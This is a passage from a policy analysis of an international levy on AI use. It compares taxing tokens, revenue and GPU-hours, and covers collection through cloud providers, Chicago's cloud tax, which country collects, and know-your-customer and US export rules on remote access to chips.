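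Many speakers of languages that need more tokens for the same text live in poor countries, so charging them more through a token levy would be hard to defend at the UN. A levy on GPU-hours would have some of the same bias, because chips have to process the extra tokens. But the extra charge would be much smaller, and nobody would see it itemised by language.

Hidden reasoning causes a different problem, because the seller often shows the customer only a summary of the model's intermediate steps. Suppose a model reasons for 20,000 tokens and then writes an answer of 500. An outsider can count only the answer, which is 2.4% of the total. If the seller left a fifth of the reasoning out of its tax return, it would omit 4,000 tokens, eight times the length of the answer, and an outsider could not detect this from the answer.

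Irwin and colleagues suggest estimating the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. This estimate might catch a seller that reported almost no hidden tokens, but one model can need far more reasoning than another for the same question, so a moderate understatement would be hard to prove. They also suggest using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can produce signed records of what ran inside them.

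Visible text offers less room for evasion. A model can build a word from one token or from several shorter ones. The reader sees the same word either way, so a dishonest seller can report the longer version and overcharge the customer. To reduce its tax, the seller would instead have to report fewer tokens than the model used, and the count cannot go below the smallest number of tokens that could produce the text.

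Friedman also objects that tokens are a poor guide to value. A million tokens might be spam or expert legal analysis, and many aren't used for work at all. This is a serious problem for a tax meant to replace lost income tax, but it matters less for a levy that charges for the use of computing. Still, a levy that ignored value would weigh most heavily on the cheapest services. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would double the price of a model that sells for 50 cents per million, but add 2.5% to the price of one that sells for $20.

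### Charging a percentage of the price

If the levy is a percentage of the price, two sellers that charge the same amount for the same text owe the same, whichever tokenizers they use. Legal analysis on an expensive model incurs a higher levy than spam on a cheap one. Hidden reasoning is also easier to account for, because OpenAI and other large sellers already include reasoning tokens in the invoice as output, although Irwin and colleagues describe them as not directly billed to the user.

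The language problem remains because sellers generally charge the same price per token in every language. A customer who writes in Mandarin receives a larger bill and would therefore owe more levy.

Charging by price also brings back the difficulties of taxing sales. A subscriber who pays $20 a month owes the same whether they use $5 or $100 worth of tokens at list prices, and a free user owes nothing. When a company sells office software with an AI assistant included, someone has to decide how much of the price is for AI. A developer can sell tokens cheaply to its own subsidiary, and a model kept for internal research has no sales to tax.

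The same tokens can also be sold more than once. Suppose a software company buys $1 million of tokens and uses them in a legal service that it sells for $5 million. A levy on both sales would charge for the tokens twice, and most of the second charge would fall on the work of the company's own staff. The simplest rule is to apply the levy only to the first sale, made by the company that runs the model.

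Economists often prefer to tax only the final sale. Korinek argues in *Future tax policy* that taxes on AI should distinguish final services from productive investment. This distinction is the basis for the business exemption that Irwin and colleagues want. In TaxProf Blog's example, someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, while someone who uses it to plan an advertising campaign would not. Casar's May article recommended almost the opposite, a higher rate for AI use by large corporations than by individuals. To exempt business use, the seller might have to know both who the customer is and what they are using the AI for.

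### Cuban's flat charge

According to Digital Today, the American investor Mark Cuban proposed in May 2026 that commercial AI providers pay the US government a flat charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, much like a sales tax. He would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices, to avoid holding back innovation.

A charge per token would be easy to calculate and could raise a lot of money. *Taxing the Machine*, a Substack essay by ranbeer, estimates that the market for access to language models was about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. At that volume, a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would raise $9 billion a year. The estimate is rough and probably out of date, but it suggests that an agency could raise $500 million a year, the top of Curl's range for one that enforces standards, with a charge of about 2.8 cents per million tokens.

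At that level, most of the objections about value and language would involve very small sums. The exemption for open-source models would be a larger problem. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, and other companies sell access to the models. If those sales were exempt, the levy would favour DeepSeek's models over closed models that used the same chips for the same work.

### The formula in H.R. 10044

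Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House as H.R. 10044 on 6 August 2026, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The bill went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. It would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as child care and construction.

PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, gives the formula in most detail. The tax applies to companies that develop certain large models, sell access to them or modify them, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. Each year, a company calculates two amounts and pays the larger:

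**token amount = token rate × fair market value of the tokens processed**

**transaction amount = transaction rate × (payments for AI services + certain dealings with related companies)**

The token rate starts at 2% and the transaction rate at 3%. Both rise if unemployment exceeds 5% on the U-4 measure, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. A letter, a pixel or a whole file could fit that definition, so it doesn't answer Douglas Holtz-Eakin's question to Bloomberg Government about how to identify a single token.

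The definition of a token matters less than it seems, because the tax depends on the value of the tokens. If a seller doubles the size of a token and the price per token also doubles, the total value is the same. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* item on the token tax, that charging the higher of two measures would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". But the two-part formula has more effect on companies that give AI away. With rates of 2% on token value and 3% on AI revenue, the token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue.

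| Company | Value of tokens | AI revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells all its tokens at market price | $1 billion | $1 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Also serves many free users | $2 billion | $1 billion | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| Uses its model only for its own work | $1 billion | $0 | $20 million | $0 | $20 million or nothing |

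The result in the last row depends on how the base is worded. PRIA describes it as tokens "processed", which would include a company's own use. The sponsor's press release, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes it as the tokens that companies sell, which would exclude that use. For an international levy, the difference could involve a lot of money, because it determines whether a developer pays the levy on the models it uses in its own research.

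Fair market value can be used when a service is free, but officials would have to estimate it. The list price is a reasonable guide for a model on public sale, though large customers often pay less. If a company has never sold a model, there is no list price, and the company would presumably compare the model with the cheapest similar one it could find.

The bill treats open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, differently. According to Casar's office, a company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. Nobody can meter that reduction, because an inspector would have to establish how many people the company would have employed without the model. Many companies that run open models on their own machines also never appear in a seller's records.

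In his May article, Casar proposed measuring both tokens and the computing power used to train and run the models. By August, revenue had replaced computing power. The earlier version would have been closer to a compute levy and would have covered training, but the government would have had to measure computing power as well as tokens, whereas companies already report revenue to tax authorities. Ramzanali lists a token tax and an AI revenue tax as separate options. For a company that sells most of its tokens at market prices, H.R. 10044 is in practice a revenue tax.

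Some people in the industry have accepted rates of this size. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Anthropic head Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10% on his company's token use. At 3%, Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 would have yielded about $348 million. If revenue stayed at that level, an agency that needed $500 million a year could raise it from Anthropic alone with a rate of about 1.1%. The rate would be far lower if the whole industry paid. The agency would not need a rate that rises with American unemployment, because unemployment would not raise its costs.

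### The tax on transmitted bits

Caslon Analytics' *taxation guide* traces the idea of taxing a unit of digital information to a 1994 report for the Club of Rome by the Canadian economist Arthur Cordell. Cordell (1996) argued in *New Taxes for a New Economy* that information technology had raised productivity without creating a matching number of jobs, and that a "bit tax" on digital communication could help share the gains. Casar makes much the same case for taxing tokens.

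In Europe, an expert group under the Belgian economist Luc Soete took up the idea of a bit tax in 1996, partly because online trade across borders was eroding existing taxes. *The 'bit tax'* (Soete and Kamp, 1996) asked only for a study of whether it could work. It reports that some officials feared even the research would put off investors, that internet users sent abuse, and that engineers replied that bits were, or soon would be, an irrelevant measure of how much people were transmitting. Bryant (1996), an engineer at a British laboratory, joked on a mailing list that he would avoid the tax by compressing each message repeatedly until it had no bits left.

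Compression would have reduced a per-bit tax on data without changing what the recipient saw. A charge per token has the same weakness. Researchers have built experimental models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers without writing it out as tokens. If developers adopted that method widely, the charge would miss this reasoning even though the chips still performed the computation.

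A flat rate per bit would also have gone out of date quickly. The engineering firm Ove Arup told The Independent that it sent 90 million megabits a year and might owe £1 million, or about 1.1 pence per megabit. At that rate, a household that now uses 500 gigabytes a month would owe about £44,000 a month. The newspaper also reported the objection that much transmitted data has no commercial value, and Friedman now makes the same objection about tokens.

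Caslon Analytics records that critics of the bit tax also complained that the technology to administer it was missing or too expensive, and that it could not work unless every country took part. The first complaint is much weaker against a tax on tokens, because sellers already count tokens to bill customers. The second applies whenever a customer can buy tokens from a seller abroad that doesn't collect the tax.

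Official support was weak from the start. European Voice (1997) reported that one of the European Commission's expert groups had rejected the tax, although parts of the Commission were still studying it. In 1999 the US Congress passed a non-binding resolution urging the president to oppose any international proposal for a bit tax and to seek an international ban on such taxes. According to Tax Notes, Congress also barred the UN from using US funds appropriated for fiscal year 2000 to promote or enforce any tax on the internet.

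## Cloud providers as collection agents

Governments could make cloud providers collect the levy from their customers, as shops collect sales tax. If every company that uses AI computing filed its own return instead, governments would receive thousands of returns, each from the company with the most to gain by under-reporting.

### Why tax systems use intermediaries

Companies already hand over a great deal of tax that others owe, such as the income tax they withhold from wages. Businesses are themselves liable for an average of 33.5% of tax revenue in the countries covered by an OECD study, which the Tax Foundation summarises.

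Marino, Pollastri and Zanardi give the usual reasons for collecting a tax through a third party. A taxpayer finds it harder to understate an amount that another party has also reported, and can't spend the tax money before it is due. Collection costs less for both sides, and revenue arrives regularly. An AI agency would value the regular income, and monthly collection would limit its losses when a developer ran out of money.

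Withholding can raise revenue substantially. In Costa Rica, credit-card companies withhold sales tax on the card sales they process. Brockmeyer and Hernandez (2022), in *Taxation, Information and Withholding*, found that doubling the withholding rate raised sales tax payments by 32% among the affected firms and total revenue by 8%, even though the tax rate and reporting rules stayed the same. Garriga studied a scheme that required some large firms to collect part of the tax in advance from their trading partners. The partners then reported more income, total revenue rose, and Garriga found no harm to the collectors' own business.

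An intermediary can also help a taxpayer cheat. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, show that reports from employers would be useless if firms and employees could collude freely. In a firm with many employees and accurate books, collusion can't last because any one employee may reveal the fraud. A good collection agent is therefore a large organisation that needs accurate records for its own business and gains little from a false return. Having few agents also helps, because the authority can then audit each one.

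*Taxation without Information*, an article by the legal scholar Wei Cui, disputes the view that modern taxes work because of outside reports, since governments use these mainly for personal income tax and collect many other taxes without them. Reports from both buyer and seller are also of limited use if the tax authority can't follow up the differences. In Uganda, the two report different amounts for the same transaction in 79% of cases, according to VoxDev, a site on development economics. Both points suggest that choosing reliable collectors matters more than having providers and customers report on each other.

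### How cloud providers measure up

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They don't rent all of it out. Google, for example, also uses its chips for its own AI laboratory and other products.

Sales are concentrated too. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). AWS had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, followed by Alibaba and Oracle with 4% each. The 21 companies named, the smallest with about 1% each, together had roughly 90%.

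These sales include storage, databases and ordinary servers, so shares of GPU rentals may differ. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) counts nine neo-clouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, among the 40 largest providers. Still, an authority that audited 30 or 40 companies would probably cover most rented computing.

But a revenue ranking can't serve as the list of collectors. Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter, and it mainly sells the use of its models. Under a levy on GPU-hours, it would mostly pay the levy rather than collect it.

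Providers already keep the necessary records because they bill from them. A provider that left an hour out of its billing system to save a customer two cents of levy would lose about $3 of rent. It could gain only by billing the hour and then leaving it out of its tax return. A provider that rented out a million H100s all year would collect about $175 million in levy. If it handed over only 90%, it would keep $17.5 million, which is less than 0.1% of its $26 billion in rent, and many employees and an outside auditor would see accounts that showed the underpayment. The argument is weaker for a neo-cloud with a few dozen employees, where fewer people would see the accounts.

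A provider with a stake in its customer may be an unreliable collection agent. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, cites Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and warns of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both sides profit from rapid progress in AI. It suggests extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers. The paper is concerned with companies evading safety rules, and few would risk false reporting just to avoid a levy of less than 1% of the price of renting compute. But a company that hid a training run from a safety regulator would also have to hide it from the tax authority.

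### What providers can see without reading customers' data

Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles in AI regulation: protecting models and data from theft, keeping records of how much computing each customer uses, verifying what customers say about themselves and their work, and cutting off those who break the rules. A collection agent has to keep records and report from them, but doesn't have to judge whether a customer's work is safe.

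The table condenses *Governing Through the Cloud*'s review of the information available to providers.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware rented and hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic across a cluster | Yes | Partly, probably at the cost of slower computing |
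| Activity of the chips in each server | Some do | Partly, probably at the cost of slower computing |
| Code and data | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

A levy on weighted GPU-hours relies on the hardware and hours, which customers find hardest to falsify. The customer's identity is much less secure.

These ratings come from conversations with providers and from the privacy policies of six of them, and they cover only cheating by customers. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and bills for usage. An authority would have to examine each provider's system before relying on it.

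The American government has since adopted parts of the scheme and dropped others. The paper's case study was a 2023 executive order that required owners of very large clusters to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Critics of the idea said it would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

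The rule on chip exports to China, in the Federal Register (2026), similarly requires the Chinese buyer to screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. These duties concern who may use the chips. A duty to report every customer's GPU-hours would be new, although the records exist.

### Chicago's tax on cloud computing

Chicago has taxed rented computer time since 1974 and now applies the same tax to the cloud. The rental is legally a "nonpossessory computer lease", in which the customer uses a computer without taking possession of it. The Chicago Department of Finance's *Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax Ruling #12* (2015) defines such a lease as access to a provider's computer to "input, modify or retrieve data or information" with almost no help from the provider's staff. It covers leased time "whether the time is fully or partially utilized", so an idle rented machine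 is taxable, as it would be under a levy on reserved hours.

In Chicago, the customer owes the tax on computer leases and the provider has to collect it. If the provider doesn't, the customer must pay the city directly. The Chicago Department of Finance's *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* (2015) adds that the city requires collection only from providers with sufficient business contacts there. The document lists rented servers and processing power among the taxable services. Free use isn't taxable, because the tax is a percentage of the payment. A company's use of its own machines isn't taxable either.

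The rate is high by the standards of an international levy. In 2016 most cloud services were taxed at 5.25%. KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026) reports that the rate for leases rose from 11% to 15% on 1 January 2026 and can't rise again before 2028. EY (2026) confirms that the new rate covers cloud infrastructure as well as software. On a GPU that rents for $3 an hour, the tax would be 45 cents an hour, more than 20 times the illustrative levy of two cents. The Illinois Policy Institute, which opposes the tax, says in *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax* that the mayor's original proposal of 14% was expected to raise $1.1 billion a year from leases of all kinds.

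Chicago's experience also shows that providers may not collect a tax even when the law requires them to. In 2015, four decades after the tax began, the city found that many providers and customers didn't know about it or what it covered. It let those who came forward settle by paying one year's tax, without interest or penalties, for most of the cloud services at issue. If an international levy had a few dozen collectors, its administrators could avoid this problem by notifying each one.

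Under Chicago's rules, when a provider can't tell how much of a customer's use takes place in the city, a customer with at least ten users can register with the city and file its own return, and the provider then stops collecting. An international levy would need to change this rule for large AI developers. Almost all of them have at least ten users, so the largest payers could otherwise go back to reporting their own use.

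### One charge from meter to audit

Suppose a developer reserves 500 B200s for a 30-day month at $5 an hour. The provider would collect the levy in five steps.

1. The provider's control system records when the reservation starts and ends, the type and number of chips, and the data centre. It shows 360,000 GPU-hours.

2. The billing system multiplies the hours by the B200's weight of 2.27, which gives 817,200 weighted hours. At two cents each, the levy is $16,344. It appears on a separate line of the invoice, below the rent of $1.8 million.

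3. At the end of the month the provider adds up these lines for all its customers and files a return. If they come to 400 million weighted hours, it declares $8 million.

4. The provider pays the national tax authority, which forwards the money to the international agency. Until then, the provider should hold it in trust, as Chicago requires, so that the money isn't available to the provider's creditors if it goes bankrupt.

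5. The authority later picks a sample of invoices. It traces each one back to the control system's log and forward to the return, and asks some customers for their copies.

If a fault takes the cluster offline for two days, the provider has to credit the developer with 24,000 GPU-hours, or about $1,090 of levy, and correct its next return. If the developer never pays its invoice, the provider should be able to claim the levy back, since it would otherwise be paying a tax it could not collect.

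A separate line on the invoice lets developers check the charge. They would complain if they were charged for too many chips, but probably not if they were charged for too few. An audit that started from the invoices would also miss any rental that was never invoiced, so the authority should take part of its sample from the control system's log.

### Resellers, specialist clouds, landlords and marketplaces

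Several companies often stand between the owner of a chip and its user. Chicago exempts a lease if the customer will lease the same property to someone else, so the tax falls only on the last lease in the chain. This suits a tax on price because each seller adds a margin. If an operator rents out a GPU for $2.50 an hour and a reseller charges $3, Chicago's tax would be 37.5 cents on the first sale and 45 cents on the second.

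A levy per GPU-hour comes to two cents whether it is collected on the original sale or the resale, because resale raises the price but not the number of hours. The authority can therefore choose the collector with the best records. The most practical choice is the last company in the chain that itself controls which chip each customer gets.

A reseller buys time from a large cloud and sells it under its own name, perhaps with technical support. The large cloud still starts and stops the machines, so it collects the levy from the reseller, which passes the cost on in its prices and files nothing. But the large cloud may not know who the final customer is, which matters for an allowance or a sanctions check but doesn't change the total levy.

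A specialist GPU cloud may lease a whole cluster to a hyperscaler, which rents it out by the hour. Suppose the levy is $0.02 per GPU-hour, and the specialist leases 10,000 H100s for 30 days to a hyperscaler that rents them out 80% of the time. The hyperscaler would collect $115,200 on 5.76 million GPU-hours. If the specialist also charged the levy on its lease, it would collect $144,000 on all 7.2 million GPU-hours, so the 5.76 million that the hyperscaler rented out would be levied twice.

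Here the hyperscaler controls who gets each chip, so it should collect the levy. It would give the neo-cloud a certificate accepting responsibility for the levy on the cluster. Without it, the neo-cloud would have to charge the levy for every hour. The remaining 20% counts as unsold capacity, as it would if the hyperscaler owned the chips, unless the hyperscaler uses the time for its own AI work.

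A landlord that supplies only the building, cooling and power isn't a provider. It bills for floor space and electricity and has no record of GPU-hours. If its tenant is a cloud company, the tenant collects the levy. If the tenant runs its own models on its own chips, it rents compute to no one and has to declare the hours itself.

**A marketplace for spare chips** matches many small owners with renters. The platform usually takes the payment, so it can withhold the levy much as the Costa Rican card companies withhold sales tax. If the platform only carries advertisements and renters pay owners directly, the owner is the provider, and most such owners would be too small to be worth pursuing.

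Double charging is most likely when the spare chips are themselves rented. A developer that has reserved 1,000 GPUs owes the levy on all of them, used or not. If it rents out 100 of them for a week through a marketplace, the platform would charge the levy a second time on those 16,800 GPU-hours. The developer should be able to show the platform an invoice proving that it has already paid the levy.

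| Arrangement | Who collects | How to prevent a second charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller of a large cloud's machines | The large cloud | The reseller files no return |
| Neo-cloud leasing to a larger cloud | The larger cloud | Certificate to the neo-cloud |
| Landlord with a cloud company as tenant | The tenant | The landlord files no return |
| Marketplace that takes payment | The marketplace | Proof that the lister has already paid |

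When a cloud company sells another developer's model, the cloud company files the return, and whoever pays for the chips owes the levy. Anthropic therefore owes it on sales of its models, and the cloud company owes it on sales of OpenAI's models before 2026. Epoch AI says that assigning this computing differently may change its estimates for the two developers by around 10% to 25%. The levy is the same under both arrangements if the contract makes clear who pays for the chips.

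### Chips, provider and customer in different states

If the chips are in Malaysia, the provider has its head office in the United States and the customer is a German company, any of the three states could claim the GPU-hours for its own return. The choice determines which authority collects the levy, carries out the audit and gets the credit for contributing.

| Rule | Return goes to | What the provider must know | Main weakness |
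|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Malaysia | Which data centre each chip is in | Misses chips in states outside the agreement |
| Provider's home | United States | Its own worldwide total | Puts most receipts in a few governments' hands |
| Customer's home | Germany | Where the customer, and perhaps its parent company, is based | Customers can rearrange their accounts |

The location of the chips is easy to establish. A provider has to know which of its buildings a machine is in, and Malaysian inspectors can visit the building. When a job runs in two countries, the provider can count each chip in the country where it is located.

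A rule based on the provider's home country needs even less information, since the provider only has to add up its own sales. But AWS, Microsoft and Google, all American companies, had 61% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, so the United States would collect most of the levy on rented computing and could leave the agency short of money by withholding the revenue.

Irwin and colleagues favour charging where the customer uses the AI, as Chicago does. The city's Department of Finance treats the location of the user's terminal as the place of use, even if the server is elsewhere. Providers usually go by the billing address. When a customer has staff inside and outside the city, the department assumes that each person's use takes place at their main office.

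Dividing the tax by where users are located works for office software, where people do most of the work at a screen. But a training run may occupy 10,000 chips and need only a few engineers to watch it. If five of the 20 engineers with access worked in Chicago, the city might tax a quarter of the rent, and the developer could reduce that share by giving logins to more people outside the city.

A rule based on the customer's headquarters would be harder to manipulate but would require more investigation. US export controls already use headquarters as a test for chip sales. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that, under official guidance from May 2026, sellers still need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company in any country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or certain other places. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, concludes that exporters have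 to investigate ownership and control as well as location. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the government has decided not to enforce, warned cloud providers about similar risks when they help foreign-headquartered companies train models. This much checking may be reasonable for national security, but it is a lot to require for a $16,344 charge on a month's rental.

States also have to agree on one rule for which country collects the levy. If Malaysia taxed the hours because the chips are there, the United States because the provider is American and Germany because the customer is German, the same hours would appear on three returns and the levy would be six cents instead of two. The hours would go untaxed if Malaysia assigned them to the customer's country, Germany to the provider's and the United States to the country where the chips are.

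The best solution is probably to charge the levy where the chips are located, falling back on the provider's country and then the customer's. If a German customer rented chips in Malaysia from an American provider, the provider would report the hours in Malaysia, or in the United States if Malaysia had not joined the agreement. If neither country had joined, the customer would declare the hours in Germany, as customers in Chicago do when the provider doesn't collect. Each hour would be charged once as long as at least one of the three states took part. The provider would need an up-to-date list of members, but for most rentals it would not need to know who owns the customer.

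### Compliance costs and the fear of informing

A large provider would have to add a table of chip weights, a line on its invoices and a monthly return. Garriga's finding that collection did not harm the collectors is encouraging, but it comes from a different tax. The cost of collection would be mostly fixed, so it would be a greater burden for small providers. If the system costs $500,000 a year to run, that is 0.3% of the levy collected by a provider renting out a million H100s, but 57% of the $876,000 collected by one renting out 5,000.

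Small providers should therefore be exempt from collecting, and their larger customers should declare the hours themselves. Chicago exempts businesses that are less than five years old and have under $25 million in annual revenue. It counts companies in the same group together and includes a predecessor's time in operation, so a large provider can't qualify by setting up a new subsidiary.

Customers may object more strongly than providers, because a provider that collects the levy could also disclose their usage data. A developer's GPU-hours indicate a good deal about the size of its next model, which rivals and foreign governments would like to know. Heim and colleagues point out that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services when told to, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.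 Privacy law gives developers only limited protection, since rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals.

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that American providers could reduce the problem by reporting on customers based in allied countries to those countries' governments. It also suggests that providers could keep most information themselves and release it only when the law required.

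A levy can protect customers' privacy better than a safety regulator could, because the tax authority can work from totals. The monthly return would list weighted hours by type of chip and data centre, without customers' names. The provider would keep the invoices, and auditors would see only the ones they sampled. An annual allowance needn't require names in the return, because the provider could charge everyone from the first hour and leave customers to claim the allowance as a refund from their home state. The refund would be at most $20,000, so a developer that didn't want to reveal its ownership could decline to claim it.

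Governments would not need customers' names if they made the provider liable for the levy, as with the excise taxes that the OECD study counts among businesses' own taxes. The provider would then recover the cost through its prices, though it might be unable to do so under existing multi-year, fixed-price contracts. Customers would also have no separate charge on which to claim a refund.

Some information would still leak. Many of the largest clusters have a single tenant, so the total for a data centre may be that tenant's total. The return could instead give a national total, with the breakdown by site available only to auditors, but that would make no difference in a country with one large AI cluster.

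## Customer records and the identity of the payer

A provider can collect a flat charge on each GPU-hour from a customer it knows only as a billing account. It needs to know more if the levy exempts small developers, because a large developer that buys through several companies can look like several small ones. Some of that information is in know-your-customer (KYC) records, the evidence it keeps of who its customers are and who owns them. The closest existing test of such records is an American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule makes a data centre's legal duties depend on how much computing it supplies to customers from certain countries.

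### What the records contain

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they help prevent money laundering. A KYC file on a company normally contains its legal name, registration number and headquarters address, the names of its owners and the source of its payments.

A customer's registration number is easy to check because anyone can look it up in a public register. Headquarters are harder to establish, because a company may register in one country and do business from another. Ownership is harder still. The owner may be a foreign company with owners of its own, and many countries don't publish who owns a company. The payment source is useful because it doesn't depend on what the customer declares. If three customers with different names pay from the same bank account, they are probably connected.

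Cloud providers are likely to have the best records on the customers that would owe the most under the levy. A customer that wants thousands of GPUs usually signs a contract, and the provider will want to know whether it can pay. A small customer can often open an account with little more than a payment card.

### How much a levy needs to know

The information required depends on how governments design the levy.

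| Feature of the levy | What someone must know about the customer |
|---|---|
| One rate on every hour, collected where the chips are | Which account to bill |
| Exemption for universities | Its legal status |
| Return filed in the customer's home state | Its headquarters, and perhaps its parent's |
| Annual allowance for each developer | Which other companies have the same owner |
| Exemption for developers below a threshold | Which other companies have the same owner, and how much they all use at every provider |

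An allowance requires less information than a threshold. If the first million weighted hours are exempt from the levy, the authority mainly has to check that each group of companies claims them only once. A threshold requires the group's total use, which no single provider knows and nobody can calculate until the year is over. The provider therefore can't decide at the time of sale whether to charge the levy, and small developers would have to claim refunds, as they could also do under an allowance.

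### American rules before November 2026

A 2021 executive order told the US Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The department's proposal of January 2024 would have required each provider to record a foreign customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses. The provider would also have had to identify the people who controlled the customer or held at least 25% of it. A separate duty to report foreign customers that trained large AI models rested partly on a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

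Even a final rule would not have been enough for a levy with a threshold, because it would have identified foreign customers but not American ones and would not have required providers to add up each customer's use.

Export law also took years to cover rented computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

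The Bureau of Industry and Security did restrict who could buy the chips. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement based on a buyer's ultimate parent to November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations. When the Bureau decided not to enforce that rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, and the Bureau confirmed in the guidance that it did.

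Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though officials dispute that the gap existed. A levy that relied on ownership would need a more stable legal definition of ownership, since providers would have to apply it to every return.

Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the exporter must describe to the Bureau of Industry and Security the know-your-customer (KYC) procedures the buyer uses to screen remote users. It must also list any intended cloud users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is located there. If the buyer is a cloud provider, the exporter must confirm that the buyer won't transfer models trained on the chips to users not listed on the licence without the Bureau's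 permission.

The list contains names but no amounts, so it would help an authority find related companies but not show what they owed. The exporter also has to get the names from the buyer. The Bureau estimates that an application takes about half an hour, which is hardly enough time to trace the owners of every cloud user.

### What counts as significant computing under the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

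"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control score for a chip's peak rate, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The table converts this threshold to numbers of chips.

| Chip | TPP of each chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
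| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

A cluster of 757 H100s is small by the standards of leading developers, but it can still train a capable model. At the pace DeepSeek reported, it could pretrain DeepSeek-V3 in about five months without exceeding the threshold.

The threshold measures capacity, because Morrison Foerster gives it as an amount of TPP, which is already a rate, with no period attached. On that reading, a customer that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold with only 19,200 GPU-hours of use, while one that rents 700 all year stays below it with 6.1 million. A levy would also have to count hours, because its revenue depends on use over a period.

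According to Faegre Drinker (2025), one exception in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let exporters send each recipient chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. This limit applied to deliveries and did not cover how long the recipient used the chips.

The rule is less clear about whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers combined. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s at the same data centre. Each has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million, which is above it. The data centre needs a licence if their computing power is counted together, but not if it is counted separately.

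Capacity at several sites counts together only if the sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing they supply to covered customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

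### How the rule identifies the ultimate parent

The supplier has to trace a customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. If a German company belongs to a Singapore holding company, which belongs to a company headquartered in Shanghai, the German company is a covered customer. If the Shanghai company owns only 30% and the founders in Singapore control the rest, the ultimate parent is probably the Singapore company.

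The supplier still needs to find out about the 30%. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The rule also covers indirect access to computing, so a data centre can't limit its checks to a reseller in Singapore if the reseller's own customer is Chinese.

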